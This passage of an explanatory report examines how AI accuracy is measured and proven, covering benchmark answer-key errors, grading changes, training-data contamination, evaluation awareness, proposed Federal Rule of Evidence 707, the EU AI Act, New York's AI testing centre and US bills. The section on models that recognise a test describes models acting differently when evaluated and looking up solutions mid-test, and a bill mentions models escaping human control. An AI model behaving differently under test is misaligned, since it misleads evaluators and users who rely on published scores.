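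The hardest tests are particularly prone to errors in their answer keys because few people can check the answers. Suppose physicists write 50 new research calculations for a test, and a model's answers agree with theirs on 45. When they recheck the other five, they find that the model was right on four and their own solutions to those four were wrong. Correcting the key raises the model's score from 90% to 98%.

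Correcting the key would be justified, since otherwise the score would measure agreement with mistaken physicists. But if researchers recheck only the answers marked wrong, they bias the result. The score can go up but never down, because they won't notice when the model and the key share the same mistake. A fairer check would also cover a random sample of the answers marked right, using checkers who don't know how any answer was marked. Even with a perfect key, 50 problems is a small sample. With 49 answered correctly, the true error rate on such problems could plausibly be as high as 11%.

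Grading can introduce errors too. When Artificial Analysis switched to a more capable model for some of its grading in August 2026, most models' overall index scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis (2026)). In September it changed the setup of a coding test so that slow but correct programs would no longer count as failures (Artificial Analysis (2026)). A model's older and newer scores may therefore differ only because the grading changed.

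GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades AA-Omniscience, so it marks its own developer's products as well as competitors'. For tests that require more judgement, such as deciding which of two reports is better, Artificial Analysis uses graders from three developers to reduce favouritism. There is less scope for favouritism when a grader only compares a short answer with a stored one, and the high error rates for OpenAI's models don't suggest that this grader was lenient towards them. Artificial Analysis could settle this by publishing how often human experts disagree with the grader on each developer's answers.

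### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include test questions and their answers. A model may then answer a test question correctly only because it has memorised the answer. If a model would otherwise get 60% of questions right but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, its expected score is 64%, although its accuracy on a customer's questions would still be 60%.

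Keeping questions secret is the main defence. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed all 600 of the first version's published questions. According to Artificial Analysis, tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of one version of its overall index and 45% of the next. They have made up more than half since October. Many other evaluators also keep their questions unpublished, but a model's developer can usually see the questions once the test has run on its computers.

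A model that can use the web may also find the answer during the test. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Artificial Analysis gives no points for any attempt that its monitoring software flags for looking up the solution.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty answers or check whether the questions are fair. As a compromise, Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of its questions. When it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions, the average difference was only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that the sample is about as hard as the rest. The company ran this comparison when it launched the new version, before developers had much chance to train on the newly published questions, so the result is little evidence about leaks. If models later do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leaks will probably be the reason.

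When the questions are private, readers also have to rely more on the evaluator's independence. Artificial Analysis doesn't build the models it ranks, but it has ties to companies that do. In November 2026, it launched a different test with Google DeepMind, whose models had the two lowest hallucination rates. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a second evaluator with its own private questions could check them.

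### Models that recognise a test

A model can also do unusually well on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish test material from records of ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones may well do better.

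A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and a model asked to look for tests may notice more of them than it otherwise would. But if a model can tell when it is being tested, its score can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use.

If a model behaves differently on tests than in ordinary use, the effect on its error rate depends on what the test measures. A model can't recall a fact it never learned, so its accuracy on factual questions should change relatively little, but how often it guesses could change a great deal. A model that has learned that tests penalise wrong answers might abstain on a bare exam question but guess when a worried parent asks the same thing in a long, untidy message. Its published hallucination rate would then be too low. For a model that has learned to guess in exams, the published rate could be too high.

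Researchers could measure whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by writing each question in two forms, one like an exam item and one like an ordinary request, and assigning one form at random to each run. Any systematic difference in abstentions or errors would come from the wording, but not necessarily from recognising a test, because an ordinary request may be harder to understand. And if the model recognised both versions as tests, the experiment would miss any difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use. The test evidence given to Houston's examiners looked like evidence from ordinary cases, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of published test questions.

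A deployer can avoid having to disguise test questions by scoring answers the model has already given. If a law firm checks a random sample of last month's questions, the model can't have recognised them as a test, because it answered them before anyone selected them. The firm could calculate all three error rates from its own work by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

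## Courts and regulators: who must prove that an AI system is accurate

A law firm can protect itself by checking a sample of a chatbot's answers, but a defendant usually can't check AI evidence this way, because the other side chose the system and may hold the only records of its performance. In American courts, the judge is responsible for making the party that offers the evidence prove that the system is reliable. But the federal rules clearly require that proof only when an expert presents the system's output.

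### AI output without an expert

Judges already reject AI evidence when the expert presenting it can't explain it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts changes to the federal rules, included two examples in the papers for its May meeting. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case, a federal court excluded a damages expert who had relied on a program's score for the importance of each patent but couldn't explain how the program calculated it. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court entered the same question into Copilot several times and got a different answer each time.

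A party can avoid this kind of questioning by not calling an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who ran a face recognition search by pressing a button and has no idea how the program works. Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, doesn't clearly apply to that witness. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) quotes a law professor's warning that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

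The other rules of evidence offer less protection. The hearsay rule keeps out many statements by people who aren't in court, since nobody can cross-examine them, but the committee thinks it probably doesn't cover machines. The authentication rule requires a party to show that a process produces accurate results, but only with enough evidence for a reasonable jury to believe it. Under Rule 702, by contrast, the judge must personally find it more likely than not that the method is reliable. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be, so a judge shouldn't call a program reliable merely because it is right 51% of the time.

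### The 2025 draft and the 2026 redraft

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which had just changed in 2023 and applies to experts of every kind. It published the draft for comment in August 2025. The draft would require "machine-generated" evidence to meet Rule 702's standards when a party offers it without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would be expert testimony. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

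The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Many thought that "machine-generated" covered far too much, since machines also generate faxes and emails. Others thought the draft created a loophole. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that it would let in more unreliable testimony, because a party that would otherwise have hired an expert might read the rule as permission to do without one (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). But the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that it would stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards for human experts (*Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*).

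Another group wanted separate standards for machines. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that judges shouldn't have to adapt terms meant for human experts to models and algorithms. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, replied that the same AI output would then face one test when an expert relied on it and a different test when no expert did.

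Capra prepared three new versions for the May meeting. One required an expert to persuade the judge that the system was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, where the other side could cross-examine. Committee members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires the party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances".

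The redraft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It also requires reasonable notice, so the other side has a fair chance to respond. It does not apply to facts that courts accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

### What would count as proof

Each federal rule has a committee note that guides judges in applying it. The draft note for Rule 707 gives "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error" as an example of proof that might replace an expert. It also lists questions for the judge: whether the training data were representative of the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether the system keeps the records needed to reproduce its output.

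These questions would have helped in several of the disputes over police technology. A prosecutor with a face recognition match from a blurred security video couldn't rely only on NIST's results for visa photographs. A defence lawyer could ask how often the program falsely matches people of the defendant's race and sex, not just how often it does so on average.

According to the note, a judge should also consider whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it, for example through a research licence. A developer that refuses outsiders access would therefore make its customers' evidence harder to use. But independence is only one consideration, so a judge could still rely on the developer's own studies to admit a result.

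The draft is least helpful on what the error rate should count. It gives no figure for a "low" rate and doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. A prosecutor could quote the low rate at which a face recognition program falsely matches two strangers. But if the police found the suspect by searching a large database, the much higher rate for the whole search matters more. SoundThinking's claim that 0.5% of its gunshot alerts are false would also look like a low error rate to a judge who didn't ask where the figure came from.

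If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges to exclude the evidence in most cases. A party can still overcome the problem with an expert who describes the system's training and with validation studies that show few errors. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney defend this approach in an article excerpted in the committee's papers. They borrow a question from two AI scholars, who ask whether you would rather fly in an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no such explanation.

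Most people would pick the second aircraft, and a good test is also worth more than a good explanation when judging evidence. PCAST took the same view of forensic examiners when it insisted on black-box studies. But a clean record can easily mislead. By the rule of three, 100 safe flights can't rule out a crash rate of 3%, which is too high for any airline to operate.

Feigenson and Carney also report that AI programs used in the justice system have had little independent evaluation, with mixed results. The exception for other proof would therefore help few parties now, because few could produce the studies.

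Under Rule 707, the party offering the evidence would have to find existing studies of the system's accuracy or commission new ones, and show them to the judge and the other side before trial. If the error rate was high, or nobody had measured it, the judge could exclude the evidence from that trial, but the police could keep using the system and another judge could admit its output.

The rule also wouldn't address mistakes that never reach a trial. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false face recognition match, and the rules of evidence generally don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant. Most police cases go to state courts, which have their own rules, although many states model theirs on the federal ones.

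### Is the rule premature?

The Justice Department would prefer not to have Rule 707. At the May meeting its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that AI evidence offered without an expert was an anticipated problem that hadn't yet arisen in court. She said judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The department feared that the rule would cover many technologies that courts use routinely and that combine AI with other software. A few commenters also wanted to wait and see how AI develops.

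Federal public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, told the committee that they already see such evidence. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, gave the example of a phone that police have seized. Copying its contents with a program such as Cellebrite may not need an expert. But if someone feeds that copy into an AI tool to find patterns or work out who is connected to whom, the tool is doing an expert's job. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said a judge could currently admit the tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

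The defenders have the better argument about timing. The shortage of court rulings is weak evidence that AI evidence is rarely offered without an expert, because defence lawyers have little reason to object when no rule clearly requires proof. Rule 611 also lets a judge ask for an expert but doesn't require it, so a defendant's protection depends on the judge. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since federal prosecutors would have to meet the new standard whenever they offered this kind of evidence, and the defenders' clients would benefit from it.

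The department's worry about definitions is harder to dismiss. The redraft uses a definition from a 2020 law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people and could include a good deal of ordinary software. A narrower definition might be out of date before it took effect, because federal rules take years to approve.

The committee voted unanimously in May to keep studying the redraft instead of publishing it for another round of comments. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could now take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to ask technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn whether the rule was needed and how parties could show that an AI system is reliable.

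That meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings and images that a party might pass off as real. The committee is considering deepfakes under a separate draft rule. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes speakers from OpenAI and Meta warning that people can't reliably recognise such fakes. However, testing whether a recording is genuine wouldn't show whether a face recognition program is accurate.

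Rule 707 is still a draft with no legal force, and it looks unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. For now, a party that offers AI output without an expert has no clear duty to prove that the system is accurate.

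### The European Union: proof before sale

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places the burden of proof on the provider, usually the developer, before anyone uses the system. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit, public benefits and policing, as well as AI that forms part of certain regulated products. Article 43 sets out who must carry out the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the requirements.

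| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, benefits, and police tools that don't use biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition searches and other high-risk biometric systems, if the provider follows recognised technical standards in full | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
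| The same biometric systems, if the provider doesn't follow the standards or none exist | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a regulated product such as a medical device | Whoever must assess the product under existing law, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for hiring, policing and the other listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. A system on the market before the new date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make the systems they use comply.

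The Act therefore lets most providers outside the product industries test their own systems. They must test each system before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, using data that suit the places where customers will use it and the people there. Choosing the thresholds in advance stops a provider from deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. PCAST had the same concern about leaving out the apparent clerical errors in the Miami-Dade fingerprint study.

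Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and it largely leaves the provider to choose the measure. Epic could have declared only an AUC for its first sepsis alert, and a hospital couldn't have worked out from that what share of alerts would be wrong on its own wards. A provider must also describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. This information would have been useful to police forces whose face recognition program worked much worse for Black women.

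Customers see the declared figures, and regulators can demand the technical records behind them. For many high-risk systems, the public will be able to find the instructions in an EU database. The database won't publish instructions for systems used in policing, migration and border control, so the people those systems wrongly flag will have the least information about their accuracy.

An outside assessment under the Act is mainly a review of the provider's evidence. The assessor, called a notified body, examines the provider's quality controls and technical documents, can access the test data, and runs its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. NIST, by comparison, runs all its face recognition tests itself. A notified body must be independent of the provider, but the provider normally chooses and pays it, much as crime laboratories choose the company that sells them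 proficiency tests. A public authority does the assessment instead when the police or immigration services will use a biometric system.

The deployer's duties are lighter. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. If it controls the inputs, it must also make sure they are suitable, which should discourage police from uploading badly blurred photographs. But it doesn't have to measure the error rate in its own work, so a hospital could comply without running a study like Michigan's.

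If a system turns out to be less accurate than its provider declared, a national regulator can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. A large company that breaks its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These penalties are much stronger than excluding one piece of evidence from one trial, but they still depend on somebody noticing the errors. Much of the information will come from the provider's own monitoring and the deployer's reports.

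### New York's testing centre

On 10 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced that the state would test AI models itself. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will bring together more than 80 researchers and use Empire AI, a shared computing facility, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. The researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy (CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026)).

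The centre is due to open before the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to file detailed safety plans, which Hochul's administration hopes the centre's researchers will review. But the researchers will get only the information that companies must disclose by law, and models still under development will stay confidential, according to Sina Finance's *纽约州州长霍楚尔推出全美首个州级AI测试项目* (2026). They can test publicly available chatbots, but they won't learn which unfavourable tests a company left out of its plan.

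The centre has $30 million from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state and its university system. It therefore doesn't depend on fees from AI companies, although more than half of the announced money comes from one donor. Access to Empire AI should also help it repeat a test when a developer updates a model, which many outside evaluators can't afford to do.

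A bad result in the centre's tests wouldn't by itself keep a model off the market. Under the RAISE Act, the state can seek penalties from a company that fails to file required reports or makes false statements in them. The tests would therefore matter most if they showed that a company had described its safeguards inaccurately. A model that often gives wrong legal advice could score badly even if its developer hadn't broken the act.

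### Bills in Congress

The VET AI Act, a 2025 Senate bill from the Democrat John Hickenlooper and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for how developers and outside evaluators test AI systems. An advisory committee would recommend qualifications for outside evaluators. This could help a hospital or police force judge whether an evaluator is competent, but no developer would have to hire one, publish the evaluator's results or fix a high error rate.

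The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require testing of the most advanced models. The Department of Energy would run the programme and could demand a model's code, training data and weights, far more access than New York's researchers will have. The bill also provides for third-party assessments and blind evaluations. The programme would test for catastrophic dangers, such as a model escaping human control, and the department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

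Under the bill, a company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no minimum score, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a model that scored badly.
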